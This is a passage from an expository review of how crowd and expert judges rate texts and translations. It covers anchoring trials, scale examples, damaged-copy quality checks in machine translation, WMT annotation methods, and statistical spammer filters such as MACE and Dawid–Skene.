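A randomised trial with academic reviewers found no anchoring. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) investigated why reviewers rarely change their scores after authors reply to criticism. They asked 108 computer scientists, all PhD students or PhD holders, to each review the same invented paper during a video call.

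Half of the reviewers saw an animated chart in which the paper's method raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63. The others saw only its first frame, where the score reached just 2.23. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page, and invited them to revise their scores. Because the experimenter blamed a fault, reviewers had no reason to punish the paper's authors for the weak chart. If reviewers anchored on their first scores, their revised scores should have stayed below those of reviewers who saw the full chart from the start.

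| Score | Frozen chart, first score | Frozen chart, revised score | Full chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The revised scores were not significantly lower than the control group's on either question, though the result is stronger for the evidence score than for the overall score. Liu and colleagues measured each difference as the chance that a random reviewer from the control group gave a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no difference. For the evidence score, the value was 0.64 before revision, and the 95% confidence interval after revision was 0.38 to 0.59, so the gap had clearly narrowed. For the overall score, the value was 0.59 before revision, and the interval afterwards was 0.40 to 0.61. Because that interval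 includes the original value, substantial anchoring in the overall scores remains possible.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may have been too small, because scores varied more than they had expected. They also left out social pressures that might make reviewers defend a first score, such as knowing that colleagues can see it.

The possible anchor in this trial was also quite different from a clear-cut example. It was the reviewer's own score for the same paper, and the experimenter gave the reviewer a good reason to change it. A crowd worker sees someone else's answer for another text, then rates many new texts without being prompted to reconsider how the example has affected their use of the scale. The trial also tested whether scores stayed too low, not whether they moved to the ends of the scale. It is a reason not to assume that every number people see will pull their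 later ratings toward it, but it provides little evidence about training on obvious examples.

### Goldilocks: examples along the whole scale

Clear-cut examples show judges only the ends of the scale. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) instead uses examples spread along the whole scale, so people can also see what belongs in the middle.

They tested the idea on three tasks: rating how toxic an online comment is, how filling the food in a photograph looks, and how old the person in a portrait is. Workers placed each item on a continuous slider. One group saw text labels along the slider, such as "Somewhat Toxic", or ages in steps of ten years. The other group saw seven comments or pictures spaced roughly evenly along the slider. Ten workers in each group placed every item.

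In the table, disagreement is the standard error of the ten placements, averaged over all items, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns show the average share of the slider between a worker's lowest and highest placements.

| Task | Disagreement, text labels | Disagreement, examples | Scale used, text labels | Scale used, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.073 | 0.064 | 77% | 79% |
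| How filling | 0.064 | 0.055 | 60% | 64% |
| Age | 0.028 | 0.044 | 70% | 59% |

For toxicity and food, examples reduced disagreement by about 13%. Workers also used slightly more of the scale, so crowding into the middle does not explain the better agreement. For age, disagreement rose by about 60%. Chen and colleagues suggest that years already give people a good shared scale for age. Replacing the numbers with portraits made workers guess the ages of the people in the examples too. The researchers therefore recommend showing text labels and examples together.

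Their full method also lets workers express uncertainty. A worker moves one marker up from the bottom of the scale, past every example that is clearly lower than the new item, and stops at the first one that isn't. The worker then moves a second marker down from the top in the same way. Between the markers is the range where the worker can't distinguish the item from its neighbours. A wide range means the worker finds the item hard to place. If workers choose narrow ranges in different places, each is sure but they disagree. If each worker gave only a single rating, researchers couldn't tell uncertainty from disagreement.

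Chen and colleagues compared the ranges with direct judgments of which of two items ranked higher. The ranges matched these judgments better than single ratings did, but they took longer to collect, with a median of almost ten minutes for ten comments, compared with about four minutes for single ratings with text labels.

To choose the examples, experimenters draw items at random from the data that workers will rate, replace those that are too similar until the set is varied, and then place them on the scale relative to one another. This avoids the problems with random text, which looks nothing like the real items and occupies only one end of the scale. The set can still miss rare extreme items, and workers who see one later have no place for it on the scale.

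For comparisons of two texts, the same approach would require showing judges a pair for each of the five answers, including one in which one text is only somewhat better. Judges would have to read a lot, and Chen and colleagues say that long texts would need a different design. They also note that items such as summaries may be comparable only when they share a source. A research team could shorten the task by showing one "somewhat" pair beside one "clearly" pair, since judges can't learn that distinction from obvious examples. None of these experiments tested the shorter version.

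### Clear-cut against borderline examples

None of these six studies randomly assigned judges to clear-cut or borderline training examples and then measured the share of ratings at the ends of the scale. Clark and colleagues came closest by recording a rise in "definitely" answers, but their examples were ordinary passages.

A direct test would need three groups of judges. The first would train on pairs of human and random text and learn that the right answer is "clearly". The second would train on pairs for which experts had agreed on "somewhat". Because these groups would differ both in how obvious their examples were and in which answer they learned to expect, a third group would see the first group's pairs but be told only which text was better, not by how much. If the obvious examples themselves push ratings toward the ends of the scale, the third group should use the ends as often as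 the first. If the effect comes from learning that "clearly" is usually right, the third group should use them less often.

All the groups would then rate the same ordinary pairs, and the researchers would keep everyone's ratings, including those of people who did badly in training. Otherwise the groups might differ because the tests had removed different people.

Such a trial doesn't need to be large. Suppose that judges normally put half of their ratings at the ends of the scale, that each judge rates 20 pairs, and that ratings by the same judge have a correlation of 0.2. With about 92 judges per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups in the share of ratings at the ends, at the usual 5% significance level. Three groups would require about 276 judges, fewer than the 390 whom Clark and colleagues recruited for each kind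 of training.

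## Machine translation and dialogue: checking judges with damaged copies instead of right answers

In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the workers who used the ends of the scale more had practised with feedback that showed them the right answers. Researchers can avoid that risk by checking judges without telling them a correct score. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues developed such a check for machine translation in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* (2015). Each judge unknowingly rates both a system's translation and, elsewhere in the same task, a copy that the researchers have damaged. An attentive judge should score the damaged copy lower, but it doesn't matter whether the scores are 90 and 60 or 40 and 20.

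The check is part of a method called direct assessment. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw one translation per screen and rated it by moving a slider with 100 positions and no visible numbers. Some workers rated fluency and saw only the translation. Others rated adequacy, which is how well the translation keeps the original meaning. They compared the translation with a human translation of the same sentence, called the reference, so they didn't need to know the original language.

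### Thirty checks in every hundred ratings

Each task had 100 items. Seventy were ordinary system translations, ten were damaged copies of ten of those translations, ten were exact repeats of ten others, and ten were reference translations. At least 40 other items separated the two members of a pair, which made it hard for judges to remember their first score.

In adequacy tasks, the software damaged a translation by deleting a run of words at a random position. The number of words depended on the length of the translation:

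| Length of translation | Words deleted |
|---|---|
| 2–3 words | 1 |
| 4–5 words | 2 |
| 6–8 words | 3 |
| 9–15 words | 4 |
| 16–20 words | 5 |
| More than 20 words | One-fifth of the total, rounded down |

For example, the 11-word sentence "The minister will present the new budget to parliament on Tuesday" loses four words. It might become "The minister will present parliament on Tuesday", which is still fairly fluent but has lost the main point. Deleting words is a poor way to test fluency, so in fluency tasks the software copied two words to another place in the sentence.

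Damaged copies look much more like the rest of the work than random text does, so judges are less likely to recognise them as tests. Reference translations are easier to spot because, in an adequacy task, the judge sees the same sentence twice and only has to notice the match. Graham and colleagues write that these items seem too obvious to be useful but caught many workers.

### A significance test for each worker

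A worker might give a damaged copy a lower score just because their ratings vary. The repeats show how much they vary when the text stays the same. For each worker, Graham and colleagues therefore compared the score differences between translations and their damaged copies with the differences between the two ratings of each repeated translation. They used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the differences together by size and checks whether one set tends to rank higher.

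One task gives a worker ten differences of each kind, and so 100 possible comparisons between the two sets. The worker reaches the 5% significance level that Graham and colleagues required only if the drop for a damaged copy is the larger difference in at least 73 of those comparisons. The researchers discarded all the ratings of workers who did not reach that level.

Someone who gives every translation the same score fails, because all the differences are zero. A random clicker passes about 5% of the time, which is close to the chance of passing the earlier ten-item test with a pass mark of 7. Doing more tasks doesn't improve a random clicker's chances, but it helps honest workers whose scores vary a lot, because the test then uses more pairs.

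The researchers tried the method on translations between Spanish and English from 2012:

| Task | Workers | Passed | Average ratings per worker | Share of ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, fluency | 102 | 54 | 280 | 52% |
| Spanish to English, adequacy | 319 | 94 | 170 | 35% |
| English to Spanish, fluency | 37 | 22 | 900 | 64% |
| English to Spanish, adequacy | 45 | 21 | 620 | 71% |

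Between about 40% and 70% of workers failed. The last column also reflects a second check, which compared all of a worker's first ratings of the repeated items with the second ratings and removed only two more people.

Many of the workers who failed the test may have been honest. Graham and colleagues call it a high bar, and they refused payment only when they had no doubt that a worker was careless or using a program. In the Spanish-to-English adequacy task, they paid for 76% of the work but kept only 35%. They attribute the low pass rate there to the quality of English-speaking workers on the platform. But these workers had also done fewer than two tasks on average, so an honest but inconsistent worker had little chance of reaching statistical significance.

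Graham and colleagues used no qualification test, partly because a worker can get someone else to take it. They paid $0.50 for 100 fluency ratings and $0.90 for 100 adequacy ratings. At the average speed of the Spanish-to-English workers who passed, that is about $1.46 and $1.27 an hour, far below the US minimum wage. Pilots that paid $1 or more per task attracted many more people whose work was unusable but not bad enough to reject.

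The remaining ratings put the systems in much the same order as the official 2012 evaluation. With equal numbers of judgments, the new method found significant differences between 69.7% of Spanish-to-English system pairs, compared with 19.7% for the official data. Screening can't explain the whole difference, because judges in the official evaluation ranked translations against one another instead of scoring them.

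### Standardising each judge's scores

Because nobody tells the judges what a given score means, one judge's 40 may be another's 70. Graham and colleagues correct for this by converting each rating $x$ by judge $j$ into a z-score,

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}_j}{s_j},$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average of that judge's ratings and $s_j$ is their standard deviation. Every judge then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system's score is the average of its z-scores.

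In this invented example, three judges rate the same five translations:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, ratings | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Judge 2, ratings | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 |
| Judge 3, ratings | 20 | 25 | 60 | 95 | 100 |
| Judges 1 and 2, z-scores | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Judge 3, z-scores | −1.19 | −1.04 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.19 |

Judge 2 is harsher than judge 1 and uses half as much of the scale, but their z-scores are identical. Judge 3 puts the translations in the same order but pushes the ratings toward the ends, and standardising doesn't undo this. The standardised gap between D and E is 0.71 for the first two judges but only 0.15 for judge 3, whose gap between C and D is too large. Z-scores remove a distortion only if it adds a constant to all of a judge's ratings or multiplies them by a constant. If obvious examples make judges avoid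 the middle of the scale, standardising leaves much of the distortion in place.

The method also assumes that judges see a similar mix of quality. If one judge rated only the best systems, their average z-score would still be zero, and those systems would look mediocre. Graham and colleagues avoided this by giving each judge roughly equal numbers of translations from every system. Standardising made little difference in their data. The largest change they mention was in English-to-Spanish adequacy, where one system moved up two places. Its raw average of 60.4 was below two rivals' 61.4 and 61.5, but its standardised average tied with one and was slightly above the other.

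### A deliberately poor chatbot

In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) built a deliberately poor chatbot to check judges of live conversation. They had no finished text to damage, because the judge writes half of the conversation. Workers on Mechanical Turk held six conversations, five with real chatbots and one with the poor one, without knowing which was which, and wrote at least ten messages in each. After each conversation, they used a slider to rate their agreement with seven statements, such as that the chatbot was fun or that it kept repeating itself.

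The low-quality chatbot picked a reply at random from old dialogues, regardless of what the user wrote, and then replaced some of the words with words from another dialogue. In one sample conversation, a user who didn't like travelling got the answer "I teach meet you, sorryy elementary school."

Ji and colleagues object to the usual gold items because a worker who gives everything a high score will pass a check made of good conversations. They say many workers try this. This objection holds only when all the gold items are good. Such workers would fail a check that also included a poor item, as in some speech tests that pair good and bad gold clips. Ji and colleagues also wanted people to rate conversations they had held themselves, which ready-made gold conversations don't allow.

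To pass, a worker had to rate the poor chatbot significantly lower than the other five. In the first run, 173 of 249 workers (69.5%) passed. In an exact repeat, only 139 of 248 (56.0%) did, a difference too large to attribute to chance, so the pass rate seems to depend a good deal on which workers take the task. In a third run, where the researchers supplied the topic, 171 of 248 (69.0%) passed.

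This test is probably easier to pass by luck than the one for translation. Most workers did a single task, so the result depended on one conversation with the poor chatbot. The seven ratings of that conversation also tend to rise and fall together. If a worker picked an overall verdict at random for each conversation and answered all seven statements to match, the poor chatbot would come last or second to last a third of the time. Either placing would count as significant if Ji and colleagues screened workers with the rank-sum test they used to compare chatbots.

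Even so, the screen seems to have separated careful workers from careless ones. Pairs of workers who passed tended to agree well, with correlations most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Among those who failed, correlations were spread over almost the whole possible range, much as they would be for random answers.

The two identical runs gave very similar results. Across ten chatbots, the correlation between the two runs was 0.969 for average standardised scores and 0.959 for raw scores, so standardising added little. Ji and colleagues don't report the correlation with workers who failed the screening included, which would show how much the screening helped. The chatbots also differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The same four came last both times, but some of the better ones changed places, including one that rose from sixth to fourth. For 82% of the pairs of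 chatbots, both runs led to the same conclusion about whether the difference was significant.

### The scale with damaged items in view

Judges don't learn to use the ends of the scale from damaged copies, because they get no feedback and never find out which items are tests. In Wolfe's experiments with skin lesions, blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on later answers. The screening also doesn't favour judges who exaggerate, because doubling the size of every difference wouldn't change the order of the differences or the result of the rank-sum test.

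But judges still see the damaged items, and very bad ones can change how they rate the rest through range-equalizing bias. The effect is probably small for translation, because a good translation with a few words missing may still be better than a poor system's ordinary output, and the 12 Spanish-to-English systems already ranged from 42.6 to 65.7 in average adequacy. The reference translations, which match the text beside them perfectly, probably widen the range more at the top.

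The poor chatbot is a more extreme case. It supplies one in six conversations and is much worse than anything else the worker sees. Range-frequency theory predicts that it will push the real chatbots' ratings up the scale and closer together.

Standardising can restore the gaps between the chatbots if they all shrink in the same proportion, but not the lost precision. Suppose two chatbots would normally be 20 points apart and a judge's ratings vary at random by about 10 points. If the poor chatbot halves the gap while the random variation stays the same, standardising enlarges both equally, so the researchers would need four times as many ratings to measure the difference as precisely. Standardising also can't separate two chatbots if the judge has already given both of them 100.

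Neither team had a comparison group of judges who saw no damaged items, and neither reported how often judges used the ends of the scale. The effect of the damaged items on the other ratings is therefore unknown.

### Professional translators at WMT

The 2012 evaluation that Graham and colleagues repeated was part of an annual campaign, now run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which research teams submit systems and people judge the output. WMT later used direct assessment for several years, but machine translation improved until crowd workers could no longer judge it well. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018) questioned whether Graham and colleagues' result held for neural systems, because errors are harder to notice in fluent text. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) cites evidence that crowd workers accept subtle errors more readily than professional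 translators do, and that professionals could tell human from machine translation when crowd workers could not. Damaged copies don't solve this problem, because a worker may notice four missing words and still overlook a wrong word in a fluent sentence.

The reference translations had also become a weak standard. A judge who compares a translation with a reference may mark it down for being different, even if it is correct or better than the reference. In 2023, the WMT organisers stopped using Mechanical Turk workers to compare translations with references and moved to professional annotators who compare each translation with the original text.

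*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. For most languages, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each error as minor or major and then scoring the passage from 0 to 100. Most of these annotators were translators, linguists or other trained staff, but for six languages the organisers hired experienced bilingual workers through Toloka. For two language pairs, annotators instead classified each error by type and severity, and a formula turned the errors into a score.

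In 2025, the organisers dropped the quality-control check of earlier years because of its cost and low reliability. Checks are expensive when professionals do the work, and in Graham and colleagues' design they took up 30 of every 100 ratings. Each annotator instead completed one control task, the same for everyone working on that language, so that the organisers could estimate how harsh and how reliable each person was. Two annotators scored each passage, and the official results are plain averages of the scores, without z-scores.

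Professional annotators didn't always agree with each other. On the control tasks, the average correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, which had three annotators, but 0.28 for Japanese, which had 40.

The organisers changed the method again for 2026. WMT (2026) announced that people would judge nearly all submitted systems and see competing translations together, and that many language pairs would have no human reference. WMT now ranks automatic quality measures by how well they match scores from this new method, contrastive ESA.

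In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English-to-Japanese translations. When the screen showed three translations instead of one, the time per passage fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points. The instructions also describe five bands of the scale. For example, a score of 65 to 80 means that the translation has minor inaccuracies and needs light proofreading. This gives annotators a guide to the middle of the scale, which damaged copies don't provide.

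Graham and colleagues had shown translations one at a time because they expected a good translation to lower the scores of those beside it. Zouhar and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the scores a translation received beside stronger and weaker ones. Appearing beside a stronger translation lowered the score by about half a point out of 100 on average, and by 1.4 points in the largest of their six estimates. Relevance scores fell much further when Karpinska and colleagues put human stories beside GPT-2's. The written bands may have kept the translators' scores steadier, but the translations were also closer in quality than the stories, and none was deliberately damaged.

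Some researchers kept using the older method. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) collected about 12,000 ratings of English–German translations on Mechanical Turk and screened the workers as Graham and colleagues had. Mechanical Turk is now closed, so anyone repeating such a study has to recruit judges elsewhere.

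## Choosing a few reliable workers, and removing honest ones who disagree

Gold items and damaged copies catch people who aren't reading, but workers who pass may still disagree widely with one another. A research team can search a large crowd for a few workers who rate alike and give them all the work, or it can let everyone work and use statistics afterwards to find those whose answers don't fit. Either way, the team may lose honest workers with unusual opinions or rating habits, which changes the resulting ratings.

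### Two hundred applicants, twelve workers

A different team from the one at Microsoft searched Mechanical Turk for people who could judge machine-written summaries (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, *A Needle in a Haystack*, 2022). Applicants had to be in the United States, have more than 1,000 approved tasks, and have an approval rate of at least 99%.

The qualification test began with a lesson on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary is grammatical, whether it is faithful to the article, and whether it captures the most important information. Workers saw good and bad examples with explained answers, then restated the instructions in their own words. Next, they judged three summaries on all six questions, and the researchers compared the workers' answers with their own. Only workers who passed an attention check and made at most one mistake could continue.

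Workers then did an endurance task that took about an hour. They read ten articles, each with four summaries by different models, and rated from 1 to 10 how well each summary captured the article's important points. Zhang and colleagues chose this question because it was the most subjective of the six. The task had no answer key, and workers passed by finishing it.

| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
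| Took the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Started the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished it | 12 |

The qualification test was hard even for conscientious people. Suppose that all 18 answers counted and that a worker had a 90% chance of agreeing with the researchers on each. The chance of making at most one mistake is then

$$0.9^{18} + 18 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{17} \approx 0.45.$$

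A worker who agreed with the researchers 80% of the time would have only a 10% chance of passing the test. Many of the 112 people who passed the attention check but failed the test may therefore have been honest workers who judged a few summaries differently.

### High agreement, uncertain accuracy

On the endurance task, the 12 survivors agreed with one another more than three language researchers who did the same work, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40 compared with 0.20. One survivor agreed poorly with the rest, and removing this worker raised alpha to 0.45. The same worker usually submitted ratings in less time than Zhang and colleagues allowed for reading the article, but they had assumed a slow reading speed of 130 words a minute, so the timing alone doesn't prove carelessness.

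Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 remaining workers a second job. In each of 30 tasks, workers compared four summaries with a reference summary and scored, from 1 to 5, how much of the information in one also appeared in the other. Eight of the 12 finished within a week. For comparison, the researchers gave the same job to eight people from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted workers, and to 276 Mechanical Turk workers who had met only the basic requirements. They also tried to improve the 276 workers' ratings with MACE, a statistical method that estimates how often each worker is guessing.

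| Workers | Number | Average per task | Tasks covered | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both stages | 8 | 8 | 30 | 0.534 |
| CloudResearch | 8 | 8 | 30 | 0.513 |
| Basic requirements only | 276 | 20 | 30 | 0.080 |
| Same, MACE score above 0.5 | 53 | 2.4 | 30 | 0.380 |
| Same, MACE score above 0.6 | 44 | 1.9 | 27 | 0.472 |
| Same, MACE score above 0.7 | 21 | 1.2 | 18 | 0.754 |

The strictest MACE filter produced the highest agreement, but it left barely one worker per task and no ratings for 12 of the 30 tasks. Simpler methods helped little. Keeping only workers who had taken enough time and done at least three tasks left alpha almost unchanged, and randomly grouping workers in fives and using each group's median raised it only to 0.19.

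High agreement didn't bring the workers closer to expert opinion. On 50 randomly chosen questions, the correlation with the experts' median score was 0.03 for the workers who had passed both stages, 0.08 for those from CloudResearch and 0.10 for those selected by MACE. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, so the experts' scores were not just noise. Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the crowd workers because the uncertainty was so large, with a 95% interval from −0.61 to 0.65 for the workers who had passed both stages. An interval that wide would be expected from about ten questions. For 50, the usual formula gives roughly −0.25 to 0.31, which would rule out a strong correlation.

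The search cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. Most applicants earned only $1, for a qualification test that paid $2 an hour. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the second job at $27 per worker for their own group, $31 for CloudResearch and $175 for each usable worker per task after filtering with MACE. The $27 can't include the search, which alone cost $43 per worker. If the whole search is counted against the eight workers who finished the job, the cost rises to about $91 each, still well below MACE's. The team would have to use all 12 workers for about eleven such jobs before the $4 saved per worker on each job repaid the search and made the group cheaper than CloudResearch.

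### Error tables and estimates of guessing

A filter applied after the work has no answer key, so it has to estimate both the right answers and the workers' reliability from the ratings. The two best-known models for this are Dawid–Skene, from 1979, and MACE, from 2013. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses both as baselines for newer methods.

Suppose six people compare ten pairs of texts and answer "A", "B" or "no difference" (written "="). Three typical workers agree on everything. A cautious worker chooses a side only when the difference is large. Another honest worker likes short texts, while the typical workers like detail, so this worker often chooses the other text. The sixth person clicks "A" every time.

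| Worker | Pairs 1–4 | Pairs 5–6 | Pairs 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three typical workers | A A A A | = = | B B B B |
| Cautious | A = = = | = = | = = = B |
| Likes short texts | A B B B | = = | A A A B |
| Always "A" | A A A A | A A | A A A A |

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to combine conflicting entries in patient records. Their method has four steps:

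1. Take the most common answer to each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Build an error table for each worker, showing how often the worker gives each answer when the truth is A, "=" or B.
3. Use the tables, and how common each answer is, to recalculate the probability that each answer is the truth.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In the example, the typical workers' votes establish the true answer as A for four pairs, "=" for two and B for four. The person who always clicks "A" has an error table in which every row is the same. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) defines a spammer as someone whose answer doesn't depend on the item, as is the case here. The model ignores such a vote because it carries no information.

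Using the error tables can also lead a model to reject the label most workers chose. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter's *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, two of three workers choose label 1, but the model gives it a probability of only 11%. This is because label 1 is rare, the two workers who chose it often use it wrongly, and the third worker is more accurate.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, use a simpler model. They assume that a worker either knows the right answer and gives it, or guesses without regard to the item. If $\theta$ is the chance that the worker isn't guessing and $\xi_a$ is the chance of answer $a$ when guessing, then

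$$P(\text{answer } a \mid \text{truth } t) = \theta\,[a=t] + (1-\theta)\,\xi_a,$$

where $[a=t]$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. As with Dawid–Skene, the software alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the workers.

MACE fits the cautious worker best as someone who always answers "no difference" when guessing. The two correct choices of a side must then come from knowledge, and the six missed differences must come from guessing. The answers on the two tied pairs could come from either. The likelihood is therefore $\theta^2(1-\theta)^6$, which is highest at $\theta = 0.25$, so MACE estimates that the cautious worker guesses three-quarters of the time.

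Filters based on agreement compare workers directly, without the model. The simplest counts matching answers. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected between two workers by chance, given how often each uses each answer. The cautious worker matches a typical worker on 40% of the pairs, compared with 24% expected by chance, so kappa is $(0.40-0.24)/(1-0.24) \approx 0.21$.

### Caution and minority taste mistaken for spam

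The table compares the six people's scores. Given one pair in which A is truly better and another in which B is truly better, the last column shows how often a worker rates the first pair closer to the "A" end of the scale than the second. Ties count as half.

| Worker | Matches a typical worker | Kappa with a typical worker | MACE's $\theta$ | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
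| Cautious | 40% | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Likes short texts | 40% | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Always "A" | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Simple agreement can't distinguish the two honest workers from the spammer. Kappa and MACE rank the spammer last, but they place both honest workers far below typical workers. A MACE cut-off of 0.5, the most lenient that Zhang and colleagues tried, would remove all three.

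Dawid–Skene keeps every worker but can reinterpret their answers. Before anyone votes on a new pair, the chances of A, "=" and B are 40%, 20% and 40%. If the cautious worker says "no difference", the chances only shift to 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%, because this worker says the same about most small differences. If the worker who likes short texts chooses B, the chance of A rises to 75%, because the model treats a consistent difference in taste as a consistent error. The model can therefore move the final labels away from the middle, or toward the majority's taste, without excluding anyone.

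The problem comes from assuming that every item has one true label. That is reasonable for the three language tasks on which Hovy and colleagues tested MACE, such as deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. Those tasks had expert answers, and in the best version of the model, $\theta$ correlated at about 0.9 with workers' real accuracy. But that version also assumes in advance that almost nobody tries "a little", which is a poor fit for a cautious judge of subjective quality.

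Dawid–Skene also assumes that items with the same true label are equally difficult. Han and colleagues found that the model failed statistical tests of fit on ratings of dental X-rays and pairs of sentences, while versions that included difficulty passed. When workers compare two texts, close pairs are harder than obvious ones, so a worker who happens to receive many close pairs may seem careless.

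For ordered scales, researchers can estimate each rater's thresholds between answers. Raykar and Yu point out in *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data* that two people who perceive items equally well may give different ratings because their thresholds differ. Their models rank raters by a measure like the one in the last column above. A random rater scores about 0.5, and the cautious worker scores clearly better at 0.72. The worker who likes short texts scores worse than the spammer, so the measure helps cautious workers but not those with minority tastes.

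Researchers often choose a cut-off from the spread of the scores. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth*, describe CrowdTruth, a set of measures that compare each worker's answers with everyone else's. They mark a worker as a spammer when the agreement scores fall outside one standard deviation for the task, and check a sample by hand. They say they want to find workers who constantly disagree without penalising disagreement itself. But if scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of workers fall more than one standard deviation below the average on any one measure, even if none is a spammer.

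### Spam filters tested on subjective questions

*Balancing Quality and Variation* tests three filters on questions where honest people differ. The filters are MACE, each worker's average kappa with the other workers, and a later version of CrowdTruth that makes more allowance for ambiguous items. The researchers also removed people at random for comparison. They needed datasets that still included the spammers' answers, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable.

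| | Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | Survey of Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 123 | 207 |
| Items, all rated by everyone | 350 | 16 |
| Scale | 3 points | 7 points |
| People marked as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |

The original research teams had identified the spammers using several kinds of evidence, such as attention checks, timing and manual review. They may have made mistakes, but they didn't rely only on whether someone disagreed with the majority.

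Each filter ranked people by reliability, and the researchers removed more and more people from the bottom of the list. They counted a decision as correct if it removed a spammer or kept anyone else. Removing no one is therefore correct for 85% of people in the safety data and 81% in the survey. No filter exceeded 81% on the survey. Because removing a spammer adds one correct decision and removing an honest person subtracts one, the filters had removed at least as many honest people as spammers at every cut-off in the survey.

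On the safety data, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody when they removed fewer than 10% of people. They worked best at about 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

All three filters also generally lowered the entropy of the remaining labels, CrowdTruth the most. Entropy is zero when everyone gives an item the same label and highest when people use all the labels equally often. CrowdTruth also reduced the standard deviation of the labels in both datasets, while MACE and kappa reduced it only in the survey.

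A smaller spread could be good if the removed variation came from spam. To check, the researchers measured how far each item's average label after filtering was from the average among everyone not marked as a spammer. On the survey, this error changed little while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, then grew. On the safety data, it also eventually grew, fastest with CrowdTruth. The researchers recommend removing fewer than 5% of people based on their labels alone, even though the real share of spammers was three to four times as high.

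They then replaced the real spammers with simulated ones to find out why the filters did so badly. When the simulated spammers answered at random, all three filters did better than removing nobody, and did best when the number of people removed equalled the number of spammers. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer in the dataset, kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them in the safety data but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always gave it looked like the most competent person in the group.

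Most real spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's. Those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, the pattern that agreement filters handle worst.

Checking the order of a worker's answers can catch these repeaters. In simulations of 72 to 80 yes-or-no tasks, the method in *Data Quality in Crowdsourcing and Spamming Behavior Detection* (Ba, Mancenido and colleagues, 2024) missed fewer than 1% of workers who kept repeating one answer and about 5% of those who alternated between two. But it missed 82% of random clickers, because an honest worker's answers also look random when the tasks come in random order. An agreement filter has the opposite weakness, so a team could combine the two, though an honest worker who gives one answer most of the time would still look suspicious.

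Some researchers use such patterns as a reason to look more closely. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) flagged raters of image safety who had chosen "not harmful" more than 35 times, then reviewed details such as the time they spent on each image. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) kept people who had given the same answer to all 20 texts, but repeated the main analyses without them to see whether the results changed.

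*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a model in which a majority group and a minority group can have different true labels for the same item. In simulations, its estimates of workers' competence correlated at 0.81 with their real competence, and it did about equally well for both groups. But it needs enough minority raters for each item, and its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%. The model would help the worker who likes short texts only if enough others shared that taste.

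### A higher endpoint share with no change of mind

RetGen's checks may have removed cautious judges along with careless ones. In the example with six workers, suppose a filter correctly removes the worker who always clicks "A". The other five put 34 of their 50 ratings, or 68%, on the endpoints "A" and "B". If the filter also removes the cautious worker, that share rises to 80%.

With several types of judge, the share after screening is

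$$E_{\text{after}} = \frac{\sum_g w_g\, r_g\, e_g}{\sum_g w_g\, r_g},$$

where $w_g$ is the share of applicants of type $g$, $r_g$ is their chance of passing, and $e_g$ is the share of their ratings at the ends of the scale. Screening has no effect on the endpoint share if all types are equally likely to pass. It raises the share if people who use the ends more are also more likely to pass.

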